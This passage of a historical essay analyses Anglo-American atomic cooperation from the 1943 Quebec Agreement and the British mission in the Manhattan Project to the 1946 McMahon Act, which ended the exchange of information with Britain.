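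The lack of an exit procedure hurt Britain more than the United States. Neither government had to give notice before leaving, or even announce that it was leaving. The Americans could stop approving ad hoc arrangements, and Britain would have no guaranteed time to prepare its own plants.

The text also has no provision for ratification. The treaty record at UK Parliament lists only a signature for each country. Neither leader promised to seek a vote or to protect the agreement in later legislation. In Quebec the day after the signing, Secretary of State Cordell Hull and Anthony Eden discussed the Senate's cooperation in approving wartime international agreements, but the Office of the Historian's entry on their conversation does not connect it with the atomic agreement.

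Congress did not know the agreement existed. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard a summary in May 1947, more than three years after Kuczynski's report to Moscow. The State Department published the text in 1954, as *Collaboration in atomic energy, research and development*, eight years after the McMahon Act was passed.

The Quebec Agreement gave Britain no right to information after the war, and this was the omission that mattered most to Britain. The Americans knew from the talks in May and July that Britain wanted to make its own bomb, yet no article promises the information needed to manufacture one. Roosevelt and Churchill tried to fill this gap in their Hyde Park note of September 1944. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written that same week, records that the president favoured complete interchange with Britain after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill would have had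 little reason to return to the question if the Quebec text had already settled it.

### A veto or a way back in

The agreement can be seen as a British success, because it gave a country with no production plants a veto over the use of its ally's most powerful weapon. Churchill valued the veto highly and read the agreement out in the House of Commons in April 1954 to show how strong Britain's position had once been. Bernstein's history gives this view some support. It shows that the consent requirement was the only part of the agreement that troubled Stimson, which suggests that he took it to be more than a formality.

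The historian Graham Farmelo considers the commercial article more important, which showed that Britain had become the junior partner. In his account, Churchill thought these were the best terms he could get and accepted the restrictions in exchange for the technical information Britain needed to build its own bomb. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, noted that the idea of an independent deterrent was "already well entrenched" by then.

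Farmelo's reading fits the text better. Britain could use its veto only if the Americans asked for consent and then respected the answer. The American advantages did not depend on British cooperation, since the plants were in the United States and withholding data required no action. But this does not show that Churchill negotiated badly. For most of 1943 Britain had had neither a veto nor much access. The agreement got British scientists back into the American project, and they would keep whatever they learned there even if the agreement later failed.

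## 1943 to 1945: how the partnership worked during the war

James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, reached America with three colleagues on 19 August 1943, the day Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement. The four men expected to start talking to American scientists at once, but American officials did not learn the agreement's terms for another two weeks. Stimson learned that he was chairman of the Combined Policy Committee shortly before its first meeting on 8 September.

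The committee met only eight times in two years, too seldom to run the work. It set up a technical subcommittee that could act alone when its members were unanimous. The Americans did not want Wallace Akers on it because of his background at Imperial Chemical Industries, so the British nominated Chadwick. He also became head of the British mission, the scientists Britain sent to work inside the Manhattan Project.

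Both sides began by exchanging reports. Groves gave the British a copy of his latest progress report to the president, and the scale of the American project staggered them, according to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983). The Americans already expected to spend more than a billion dollars, while Britain spent about half a million pounds, or roughly $2 million, on its own project in 1943. Chadwick concluded that Britain should give up any idea of a wartime project at home and send its best people to America. From then on he tried to meet all of Groves's requests for help.

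This was probably the right decision, but it meant Britain would finish the war without production plants, and its knowledge of how to build them would depend on which parts of the American project Groves let it see.

### Where the British worked

The British group at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, eventually numbered 19. Groves had at first wanted them to work as a separate team, with Chadwick assigning their tasks. The laboratory instead placed them in its existing groups, where they saw much more of the work. Six of the 19 came to lead joint British and American groups.

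Otto Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the quantity he and Rudolf Peierls had tried to calculate in Birmingham. In his most dangerous experiment, a slug of enriched uranium fell through a hole in a larger assembly that was almost critical. Together, the two pieces could sustain a growing chain reaction for a fraction of a second before the slug dropped clear. According to Lee, this work made a field test of the uranium bomb unnecessary.

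Most of the others worked on implosion and on assembling the bomb. Peierls, who took over as head of the mission at Los Alamos when Chadwick went back to Washington, led a group studying how materials flow under the pressure of an implosion. An explosion that starts at one point spreads outwards in a sphere, so several charges around a ball of plutonium will squeeze it unevenly. James Tuck suggested evening out the pressure with explosive lenses, blocks that combine faster and slower explosives to bend the wave so that it closes in on the ball from every side at once.

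William Penney, an expert on blast waves, worked out how high above the ground a bomb should explode to do the most damage. He was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese target cities, and he watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation aircraft.

Mark Oliphant took a second group to Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence was developing electromagnetic separation. In this process, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter isotope follows a slightly tighter curve. Oliphant's group grew to about 35, and he ran the laboratory when Lawrence was away. Its members had complete access to the process at Berkeley and at the production plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Philip Baxter, a chemist from Imperial Chemical Industries, became personal assistant to the general manager at Oak Ridge. Groves did not object to Baxter's employer, although Akers had lost his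 seat on the subcommittee because of his connection to the same company.

Gaseous diffusion went less well, although the British had done more work on it than on any other industrial process. Akers arrived with fifteen experts in December 1943, when the Americans were struggling to make a barrier that worked. The British preferred a design using powdered nickel but doubted it would be ready in time. They also thought the plant was unlikely to reach full production before the end of 1946, eighteen months later than planned. This annoyed the Americans, and most of the experts went home in January. Groves chose the nickel barrier anyway, and the plant was producing enriched uranium by June 1945.

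The visit was still useful. Chadwick and Oliphant used the experts' report to persuade Groves to accept a lower level of enrichment from the diffusion plant and finish the enrichment electromagnetically. A factory in Wales, the only one that made the right nickel powder, supplied about 5,000 tons of it at British expense. But the break in cooperation had already done some damage, because the American engineers had committed to a design and could no longer adopt British ideas that required major changes.

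By late 1944, British access looked almost the opposite of what Bush had proposed two years earlier. He had wanted to close bomb design and electromagnetic separation to the British and keep diffusion open to them. Instead, the British were working throughout most of Los Alamos and the electromagnetic project, and the last of them had left diffusion. The Americans had opened the fields in which they were short of skilled people, largely regardless of how much work Britain had done in each.

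### How much the British contribution mattered

The official history of the Manhattan Project describes the British contribution as "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering side as "practically nil". Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought the British had been "absolutely essential" to his division's work. He wrote that without them the final weapon might well have been considerably less efficient.

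Groves's accounts of British help varied. In August 1945 he thanked Chadwick's team for "their own great contributions to the success of our project". In his memoir, published in the early 1960s, he called British help "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without active British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. These statements can largely be reconciled, because Groves valued the early British research and Churchill's persistent interest but thought American scientists could have managed without Chadwick's team.

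The historian David Kaiser considers the visitors' contributions valuable, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The British Mission*. Fakley thinks they cannot be measured objectively, and adds that the British improved morale and gave a closed community second opinions. Fakley was a senior nuclear adviser at Britain's Ministry of Defence, and Penney himself edited his article, so it is hardly neutral. The American government also had a national interest in its official verdict.

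Lee doubts that the British were indispensable, but asks whether the weapon would have been ready by August 1945 without them. The case that their absence would have caused a delay is strongest for the plutonium bomb. Implosion became urgent in 1944, just as the British specialists were arriving, and the Italian-American physicist Bruno Rossi later said that without Tuck's work the plutonium bomb could not have exploded in August 1945. One colleague's recollection cannot settle this, since someone else might have solved the problem a little later, but it seems plausible that the British saved the project some months.

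Even if British help had saved the project many months, it would have given Britain little to bargain with after the war. Chadwick could have threatened to withdraw his scientists in 1944, when losing them would have hurt the project, but once the bombs worked, the Americans had the designs and no longer needed the scientists.

### What Britain could take home

The main site closed to the British was Hanford, where the reactors made plutonium. Wellerstein reports that the British were almost completely kept out and that Chadwick visited once. At Los Alamos, the British could not join the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. The Montreal laboratory now received American heavy water but got nothing from Hanford.

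Groves could cite the text of the Quebec Agreement to defend these exclusions. His biographer Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, argues that the clause on "ad hoc arrangements" for large plants was just what Groves needed to control the exchange. Norris also thinks Groves was strongly anti-British. That may be true, but Groves got on very well with Chadwick and gave Oliphant's group free access to a large plant. British access depended more on the project's needs than on any general dislike of the British.

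The compartments affected the four kinds of atomic knowledge very differently. Basic science was the easiest for the British to take home, because they had helped make the measurements at Los Alamos and knew the results.

The British scientists at Los Alamos also learned most of what they needed about weapon design. Those working on implosion had to know how plutonium would behave in the bomb, so they learned a good deal about the metal without seeing a production reactor. But their knowledge was fragmentary. Anthony French, who worked in the group studying fusion weapons, later recalled that he had nothing to do with the fission bomb at Los Alamos. Lee points out that after the war the British had to put such fragments together and then learn to make the components with unusual accuracy.

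Britain gained least from the partnership in plant design. It knew electromagnetic separation thoroughly and diffusion fairly well, but its post-war programme began with plutonium reactors. Nobody in the mission had helped to run one at Hanford, extract the plutonium from the irradiated uranium or shape the metal. Groves placed the few dozen British scientists where the wartime project needed them, and it did not need them at Hanford. Someone in London planning for a future British bomb would have sent several there.

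### Uranium from the Congo

Britain had a stronger position in raw material, because the Americans could not get the best ore by building another plant. On 13 June 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a declaration creating the Combined Development Trust, a joint body to buy and control uranium and thorium and to stop the partners from bidding against one another. The trust had three American trustees, two British and one Canadian, the same division as the Combined Policy Committee. Groves became its chairman. The United States was to provide half the money, and Britain and Canada the other half. The first $12.5 million came from an American Treasury account outside the usual audits.

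The Shinkolobwe uranium mine in the Belgian Congo had closed and flooded. Britain took the lead in negotiating its reopening because British investors held about 30 percent of the shares in its owner, Union Minière. Under the agreement that Spaak sent to the American ambassador in September 1944, the trust would buy ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide. At the price of $1.45 a pound negotiated that May, the ore would cost about $5 million, which was very little by the project's standards.

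The agreement also gave the American and British governments first refusal on all uranium and thorium from the Congo until the contract was complete, and for ten years after that. Belgium could keep reasonable quantities for research and industry, but it could not use the ore for energy unless both governments agreed. In return, they promised to let Belgium participate "on equitable terms" if they used the ore for commercial power.

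This right was more durable than anything in the Quebec Agreement. It would last until at least the autumn of 1954. Belgium had granted it to Britain as well as to the United States, so Congress could not cancel Britain's right, even though it could forbid American officials to share information with Britain. The Americans would also keep needing ore for their plants, whereas they needed to hear Tuck's idea about lenses only once.

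Britain had no wartime use for the Congo's ore, so all of it went to the United States, and Britain could bargain only over later deliveries. The agreement with Belgium did not say how the two buyers should divide the ore, so they would have to settle that together. After the war, this need for agreement became Britain's best means of getting the Americans to negotiate.

### The promise at Hyde Park

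Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the military and industrial uses of atomic energy at Hyde Park on 19 September 1944, according to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian. They then initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written note of what they had agreed.

In the Hyde Park aide-mémoire of September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project and seek international control of it. They wrote that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", who should be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. They also promised that "full collaboration" on Tube Alloys for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

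The note's third point, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), ordered enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who was advising Los Alamos under British auspices. Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) takes this order as a sign of Churchill's immense distrust of Bohr, and describes the whole note as an attempt to keep the weapon in American and British hands.

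On paper, the note's second paragraph repaired the main weaknesses of the Quebec Agreement. It covered the years after the war and gave Britain a veto over ending the collaboration. It also mentioned commercial purposes, which the earlier agreement had left to the president's judgement. But it did not define "full collaboration". A British official could read the phrase as covering the plans for Hanford, and an American could reply that the two countries had been collaborating fully for a year without sharing them. The note had no procedure for resolving such disputes, and it depended on the personal word of Roosevelt, who died seven months later.

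### Consent to the bombing of Japan

Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan on 4 July 1945, at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee in the Pentagon. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who had replaced Dill after his death, conveyed London's agreement and added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with President Truman at their coming meeting in Berlin. The committee "took note" of the agreement.

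The minutes record no debate on the point, no British conditions about targets, timing or a warning, and no explanation of how London had reached its decision. When the committee turned to disclosure, Stimson spoke at more length about how much Truman should tell Stalin in Berlin. He expected the Americans to use the bomb within a few weeks of that conference. The first test was still twelve days away.

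The Americans took the procedure seriously. They obtained Britain's consent before they acted, through the body the two leaders had created, and recorded it. If they had regarded the Quebec promise as meaningless, they could have told Britain afterwards.

As a decision about Japan, however, Britain's consent was close to a formality. The Americans were already choosing targets, with Penney's help, and Churchill had accepted possible use against Japan at Hyde Park the previous September. The "mature consideration" mentioned there may have taken place in private, but the committee's minutes do not record it. Because Britain was willing to see the bomb used, we cannot tell from this episode whether a British refusal would have stopped the bombing. A refusal would probably have led to an urgent conversation between Truman and Churchill, in which the Americans had the advantage of controlling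 all the aircraft.

### The missing American copy

Wilson mentioned the Hyde Park aide-mémoire at a committee meeting in June 1945, but the American officials could not find their copy.

One copy had certainly stayed with Roosevelt, who had died in April. Churchill's secretary, John Martin, recorded this in a handwritten note on the British version, adding that another copy went to Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, to pass on to Lord Cherwell. But the committee's American members had no copy on file, so Stimson asked Sir John Anderson for a photograph of Britain's.

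The photograph reached Stimson on 18 July 1945, during the Berlin conference and two days after the first atomic test. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill explained that a special section of the Air Ministry had taken it and a "trusted officer" had flown it out. The photographed document's typed heading gave the date as 18 September, but Martin had written in the margin that the conversation was "actually 19th".

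Groves doubted that the document was genuine. The American original was found only years later, among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, Vice Admiral Wilson Brown. Apparently, someone who did not know the code name "Tube Alloys" had filed it as a paper about naval guns.

The misfiling weakened Britain's position, because British officials had to prove that the promise existed before they could ask anyone to keep it. Finding the original in June would have spared them that argument, but Truman would still not have known what "full collaboration" required of him, and Congress would still have had no obligation to respect a note it had never seen.

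## August 1945 to mid-1946: why the promise of full and effective cooperation failed

By the time Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Quebec Agreement had served its stated purpose. Of the two men who signed it, Roosevelt had died and Churchill had lost the July election to Clement Attlee, the Labour leader.

*Nuclear Rivals*, Paul's history of Anglo-American atomic relations, treats this change of leaders as a turning point. The change certainly removed the personal understanding behind the Hyde Park note. But Groves had kept the British out of Hanford while Roosevelt was alive, so the shift in what Britain wanted probably mattered more. Britain had sent scientists to help finish a joint weapon during the war, but now it wanted its own production plants. In December 1945 a secret committee of ministers approved the first British production reactor as a matter of the highest urgency. They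 chose plutonium mainly because a reactor would cost less than a separation plant with the same output.

President Truman was still learning what he had inherited. On 30 October 1945 a British MP named Blackburn revealed some of the Quebec terms in the House of Commons, and reporters asked Truman about them the next day. Blackburn recalled in a later parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1951) that Truman had said, "As nearly as I can find out", Britain, Canada and the United States were in "equal partnership" on developing atomic energy. Churchill told the Commons that this was a satisfactory statement of the position. Truman's uncertainty should perhaps have worried him more, because a president still learning the terms of the partnership could easily come to a different view of them later.

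### The two documents of 16 November 1945

Attlee went to Washington in November to seek new arrangements for sharing information. The need was urgent because, as he later reminded Truman, the Americans had told the British when the war ended that the supply of information must stop until the governments concluded such arrangements. Attlee took Sir John Anderson with him, and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, joined them.

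On 15 November, with Attlee and King beside him, Truman read their joint declaration to reporters at the White House (Truman Library, 1945). It proposed a United Nations commission to work out international control of atomic energy. Vannevar Bush drafted most of the text, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

The next day the leaders signed a secret memorandum of only three points about their own partnership. They desired "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" between their countries. They agreed that the Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust should continue in a suitable form, and asked the committee to recommend arrangements for this cooperation.

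Groves and Anderson signed a longer paper the same day that set out what might replace the Quebec Agreement. They addressed it to the committee's chairman, Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War.

| Subject | Quebec Agreement (1943) | Leaders' memorandum (16 November 1945) | Groves–Anderson paper (16 November 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb against others | Only with the other government's consent | No provision | Only after prior consultation |
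| Giving information to other countries | Only with the other government's consent | No provision | Only under an agreed common policy or after prior consultation |
| Scientific information | "Full and effective interchange" on research and development, between people in the same section of the field | "Full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy generally | Full and effective cooperation in basic scientific research |
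| Large plants | Ad hoc arrangements that help to finish the project early | No separate rule | Cooperation desirable in principle, through ad hoc arrangements that the committee considers mutually advantageous |
| Britain's commercial use of atomic energy | On terms set by the president | No provision | Quebec's restriction lapses |

Anderson was giving up a good deal on the bomb itself, because the United States would have to consult Britain before using it but would no longer need Britain's consent. Britain would lose its veto, but it would also escape the president's power over its atomic industry. That was probably a fair trade for a country about to build reactors, since Britain could not have enforced the veto anyway.

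The information clauses caused the trouble. The Quebec Agreement had used "full and effective" only for scientific interchange. In their memorandum, the three leaders applied the same words to atomic energy as a whole, while Groves and Anderson applied them the same day only to basic research. Officials in London and Washington could therefore quote the phrase accurately and mean quite different things by it.

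### A new agreement and the United Nations Charter

The Combined Policy Committee took up both documents in early December. Patterson explained that Attlee's visit had been too short to prepare a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement, so Groves and Anderson had worked out "heads of an agreement" for discussion. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, understood their paper as general guidance for carrying out the leaders' memorandum. The State Department's minutes show no attempt to decide how much authority the paper had. But Patterson insisted that the new document would supersede the whole Quebec Agreement, including its commercial article.

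The members told a subcommittee of Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft an executive agreement. Congress, which was then considering atomic legislation, could override this agreement just as it could the one Britain was about to replace.

The subcommittee had a draft ready for the committee's meeting on 15 February 1946. The State Department's list of the diplomatic papers, *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, includes both the draft and the meeting. The terms were generous. According to Arneson, the three governments would cooperate fully and effectively in exchanging the information their atomic programmes required. In a separate exchange of letters, Truman and Attlee would record that Britain's industrial and commercial use of atomic energy should be unrestricted. Britain's programme included reactors, so on a natural reading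 the draft would have covered reactor information, which Groves had withheld throughout the war.

The American members then raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter. It requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement made after the Charter came into force on 24 October 1945. The UN then publishes them. The Quebec Agreement was older and could stay secret, but a replacement could not. Publishing one would have been awkward because the three governments were about to ask the rest of the world to accept international control of atomic energy, and other delegations would have read that they had just agreed to help one another build plants.

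While the committee was discussing this, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. This gave the Americans a second objection, unrelated to the Charter. They doubted whether any agreement should help put plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain would be in another war.

In April the British proposed a way round Article 102. The committee would record some conclusions in its minutes, and the three governments would cooperate on that basis, without signing a new agreement, until the United Nations talks produced a result. The American members replied that this would still change the basis of cooperation laid down at Quebec, so the governments would have to report it. The Canadian member supported them. The British pointed out that the memorandum of 16 November now had no effect, and that cooperation was neither full nor effective. On 15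 April the committee gave up and referred the matter back to the three governments.

The American answer was legally respectable, since a binding commitment between three governments is still an agreement when it is recorded in the minutes of a meeting. But the leaders had signed their November memorandum after the Charter came into force, and had kept it secret. Article 102 only prevents parties from relying on an unregistered agreement before a UN body; it does not cancel the agreement. And in January 1948, when the Americans wanted ore that Britain was holding, the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement through an agreed minute of this same committee, although the Charter had not changed. American officials may have been sincere about Article 102 in 1946, but they found it much easier to get round once they needed something from Britain.

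### The telegrams between Attlee and Truman

Attlee appealed to Truman directly the day after the deadlock. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs, gives extracts from their correspondence. In his telegram of 16 April, Attlee argued that "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full interchange of information and a fair division of the raw material. He wrote that technical and engineering knowledge had accumulated in the United States because the partners had chosen to build the wartime plants there, and that cooperation now required the Americans to share it.

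Truman replied four days later that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to give Britain plant designs after the war, or help in building and running plants. The question was therefore whether the November memorandum had done so. He called its language "very general" and said nobody had told him it was meant to commit the United States to help with another plant. He wrote, "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum." He also thought helping Britain build a plant at that time would be "exceedingly unwise" for both countries.

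Truman then reminded Attlee that they had issued their public declaration on international control on 15 November. He did not want anyone to say that they had secretly agreed the next morning to build a new plant in Britain.

In Arneson's later summary, Truman limits "full and effective cooperation" to basic science, which closely matches the Groves–Anderson paper. In the extracts Truman chose for his memoirs, he relied more on what he had intended when he signed.

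Attlee also urged Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, to take a strong position on what the memorandum meant, but King declined, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946). A Canadian diplomat instead sent the Americans a short letter saying that King's understanding of the agreement was "indicated by the fact" that Canada had given the United States full information on all its atomic work, during the war and since. An American official was permanently stationed at Chalk River, Canada's reactor site, and could get a complete picture of the plant.

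Acheson thought this letter was a way to avoid interpreting "full and effective cooperation" at all. He was probably right about the motive, but the example of Canada opening its plant to an American official helped the British case. If that visit showed what Canada understood by the phrase, then the phrase covered plants.

Much of Attlee's long reply of 7 June was history. He recalled that British scientists had been among the first to explore the bomb, and that Britain had then supported the American project "in the confident belief" that the knowledge gained there would be freely available, while concentrating at home on radar and jet engines. He argued that the Quebec Agreement had not ruled out an exchange on large plants. He also found it surprising that the Americans would not make a new agreement, proceed under the old ones or let cooperation continue by administrative action.

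Attlee saw no conflict with the public declaration either. The three countries' special relationship in this field was already on record, and he thought their cooperation could continue until a wider international system replaced it, which he did not expect soon. At a meeting of Commonwealth leaders on 3 May, he had said he was inclined to be sceptical about control through international inspectors, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* published by Australia's foreign ministry. The American position required Britain to hold back until the United Nations had finished its work, and Attlee doubted that it ever would. The United States could wait more easily because it already had its plants.

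### How far the documents support each side

Truman had the better argument on plant designs. Attlee was right that the Quebec Agreement did not rule out an exchange on plants, but the agreement judged such exchanges by whether they helped finish the wartime project, so it gave Britain no right to one after the war. The Groves–Anderson paper, which Britain's negotiator had signed, left plants to case-by-case arrangements. In the leaders' memorandum, the signatories only "desire" cooperation, which is a weak basis for claiming the drawings for Hanford.

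Attlee's argument about sacrifice is also weaker than it sounds. Britain did leave production to the Americans, but the plants it gave up could not have been finished during the war. Younger, a minister in Attlee's government, came close to admitting this in the 1951 debate. He told the Commons that concentrating production in North America had been a deliberate policy, that it inevitably delayed development in Britain, and that "one cannot have it both ways".

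The United States had no duty to hand over every design, but the documents favour Attlee on whether it had a duty to cooperate. The leaders had told the committee to recommend arrangements for full and effective cooperation. Its American members blocked a formal agreement and then an informal one, and the record shows no alternative that they were prepared to accept. Even on the American reading, Britain should have continued to receive basic science, and the Groves–Anderson paper described cooperation on plants as desirable in principle. A partner that accepts that principle ought at least to consider requests one at a time.

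Attlee made his best point when he asked Truman why the partners should continue joint action on raw materials but abandon it on information. Truman sent no immediate answer. The Americans gained most from the joint action on raw materials that continued after the war. In July 1945 the committee had allocated all uranium supplies to the United States for the rest of the war, and the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* shows that the British pointed out at the time that this would leave them with no reserve. In December, at the meeting that began work on the new agreement, the members reaffirmed without dispute that the partners should try to get exclusive control of uranium and thorium deposits wherever they were.

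Roitto (2015), a dissertation on British atomic policy, suggests that the Americans used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to strengthen their own position in the post-war world. The contrast between American cooperation on ore and on information is consistent with that view, but officials may also have simply kept the arrangements that were useful to them and found reasons to postpone the rest. The correspondence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the effect on the British reactor programme was the same.

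### When the information stopped

All this happened before Congress passed the McMahon Act. Attlee said the American supply of information stopped when the war ended, almost a year before the Act became law. In April 1946 the British members of the committee complained that they were not getting the information their programme needed. Truman replied that month, disputing the obligation to share it but not claiming that the United States was still doing so.

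Some contact continued. Lord Portal, the wartime air force chief who now ran the British project as head of production, visited the United States in May 1946, and Groves advised him not to build a reactor. Portal had also heard that the Hanford reactors were in serious trouble because neutrons were damaging the graphite. Britain most needed this kind of operating experience, but Portal heard only about the problem and did not get the engineering data that would have helped him avoid it.

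It is hard to say how much this delayed Britain. According to a State Department record, Makins privately suggested to Acheson in 1947 that the difficulty in London was partly practical but "in large part psychological". He was looking for a compromise, so he had reason to make the problem sound small.

Churchill later told the Commons that his wartime arrangements had been "allowed to slip away after the war", and Attlee replied that the American Senate was largely responsible (Hansard, 1953). Attlee's own telegram of June 1946 contradicts this, at least about how the exchange of atomic information stopped. Officials under Truman had stopped it and then declined to restart it.

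The McMahon bill affected Anglo-American cooperation before it became law. The British had told Truman they feared it would prohibit sharing atomic secrets with any foreign power. Truman recalled that he could make no statement of policy to Britain until Congress had acted, so he did not immediately reply to Attlee's June telegram. Until he signed the Act on 1 August 1946, he could still have ordered his officials to resume the exchange, but after that he needed the consent of Congress.

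## 1946: how the McMahon Act ended the exchange

The law that cut Britain off grew out of an American dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. Two War Department lawyers drafted the first bill, which proposed a commission of five civilians and four military officers. A revised version, the May–Johnson bill, reached Congress on 3 October 1945. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb disliked it. The bill would have placed a powerful administrator, who could be a serving officer, under part-time commissioners, and anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held the bill up in the Senate.

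On 20 December Brien McMahon, who chaired the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, introduced a rival bill with five full-time commissioners and liberal rules on scientific research. He presented the choice as one between civilian and military control, although the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, Groves opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security provisions were weak, wanted more military members, and objected to civilian custody of the weapons.

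McMahon asked the president for his views. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman (1946) praised the committee's hearings as thorough and impartial and called the subject one of "paramount importance and urgency".

The two sides compromised on an amendment by Vandenberg, which created a Military Liaison Committee. Under the final Act, if the committee objected to an action by the new Atomic Energy Commission, it could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take the dispute to the president. The Senate passed the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 1 June 1946. The House passed its own version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and a conference of the two houses removed most of the substantive amendments. Truman signed the Act on 1 August, and the Commission took over from the Manhattan Project at the start of 1947.

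### From dissemination to control

McMahon's bill originally had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which had become "Control of Information" by the time Congress passed the bill. The main event between the two versions was a spy scandal in Canada.

On 16 February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed a spy ring. Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session of his committee to hear Groves, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and Secretary of State James Byrnes. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. British police arrested May in London in March.

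The news broke at a terrible time for Britain. The day before, the Combined Policy Committee had been discussing a generous new agreement on exchanging information. Now senators knew that a British scientist in the joint programme had been a spy. His case also seemed to justify Groves's wartime restrictions on the Montreal laboratory.

The more conservative members of Congress then toughened the section on information. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, defended what remained of the original approach against the charge that it would "give away the secret of the bomb". She argued that America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could preserve its lead in research. Some of that thinking survived in the final text. Under section 10, the Commission was to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas.

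Congress would probably have protected production secrets even without the Nunn May spy case. When Truman announced the bomb in August 1945, he said that the government did not intend "to divulge the technical processes of production" (quoted in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*). The May–Johnson bill already included criminal penalties for disclosure four months before the scandal. The spy case made the penalties much harsher and left little support for a more open law.

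### What the Act prohibited

The McMahon Act, as passed, defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Data was restricted even if nobody had marked it secret. The definition also applied regardless of who had made the discovery, so it covered British results in American files.

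Section 10 of the McMahon Act restricted sharing with other countries in two ways. First, it set a policy of "no exchange of information with other nations" on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. A joint resolution has to pass both houses, so Truman could not lift the restriction himself. Second, it made disclosing restricted data a crime in certain circumstances.

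| What the person did | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed or acquired restricted data | Intended to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |
| Disclosed or acquired restricted data | Intended to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Disclosed restricted data | Had reason to believe someone would use it to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

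Suppose that in early 1947 an engineer at Hanford wants to tell Lord Portal's staff how neutrons are damaging the graphite in the reactors. This is restricted data because it concerns the production of fissionable material. If he shares it to help Britain, he could go to prison for 20 years, though he would not face the death penalty because he means no harm to the United States. Even if he claims that he was only answering a colleague's question, he could still get ten years because he has good reason to believe that Britain will benefit.

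He could ask the Commission to release the information first. But under the definition, the Commission could release only what was safe to publish, and the Soviet Union could read anything published. The more useful the data would be for building a plutonium reactor, the less likely it was to pass this test. The section had no separate category for information that was safe to give to an ally but not to publish.

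The Act left some room for interpretation. Its policy against exchange referred only to "industrial purposes", and its penalties depended on what the person intended or had reason to believe. An official could argue that an exchange served American defence and fell outside both rules. In 1948 the partners agreed to exchange information in a few areas, as far as their laws allowed. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution, so the government could also choose not to prosecute an offender, but an engineer would have been unwise to rely on that.

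The Act also barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to a foreign government, and barred anyone from "directly or indirectly" engaging in its production outside the United States. An American company therefore could not help Britain build a plutonium plant, even without disclosing restricted data. But the Commission had broad powers to buy uranium ore, so the United States could keep buying from the Congo even though the Act had stopped it from sharing knowledge of production plants with Britain.

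### Section 8 and the Quebec Agreement

One of the purposes listed at the start of the Act is to run the atomic programme consistently with "international arrangements made by the United States", but this did not cover the Quebec Agreement. Section 8 defines an "international arrangement" as a treaty approved by the Senate or an "international agreement hereafter approved by the Congress", and neither the Senate nor Congress had approved the Quebec Agreement. A British official could easily have taken the opening wording to include it.

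"Hereafter" applies to the approval, which suggests that Congress could still have approved the old agreement after passing the Act. That would not have helped much, because the next clause lets an international arrangement override the Act only if it was "made after the date of enactment", and the Quebec Agreement was made three years before. To protect exchange with Britain, Congress would have had to amend the Act or approve a new agreement.

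Because of section 8, Britain had only a very weak argument that Congress never meant to override a promise to a wartime ally. Without that section, Britain's position would still have been poor, but a lawyer might have made the argument by pointing out that American courts try to interpret unclear statutes in a way that avoids breaking international commitments.

The definition can be explained equally well as a trap for Britain, set by an official who knew about the wartime agreements, or as innocent drafting. Congress expected the United Nations to negotiate a system of atomic control, so someone writing a law in early 1946 would naturally have made room for a future treaty while requiring Congress to approve it. A senator who had never heard of the Quebec Agreement would have had no reason to add an exception for it.

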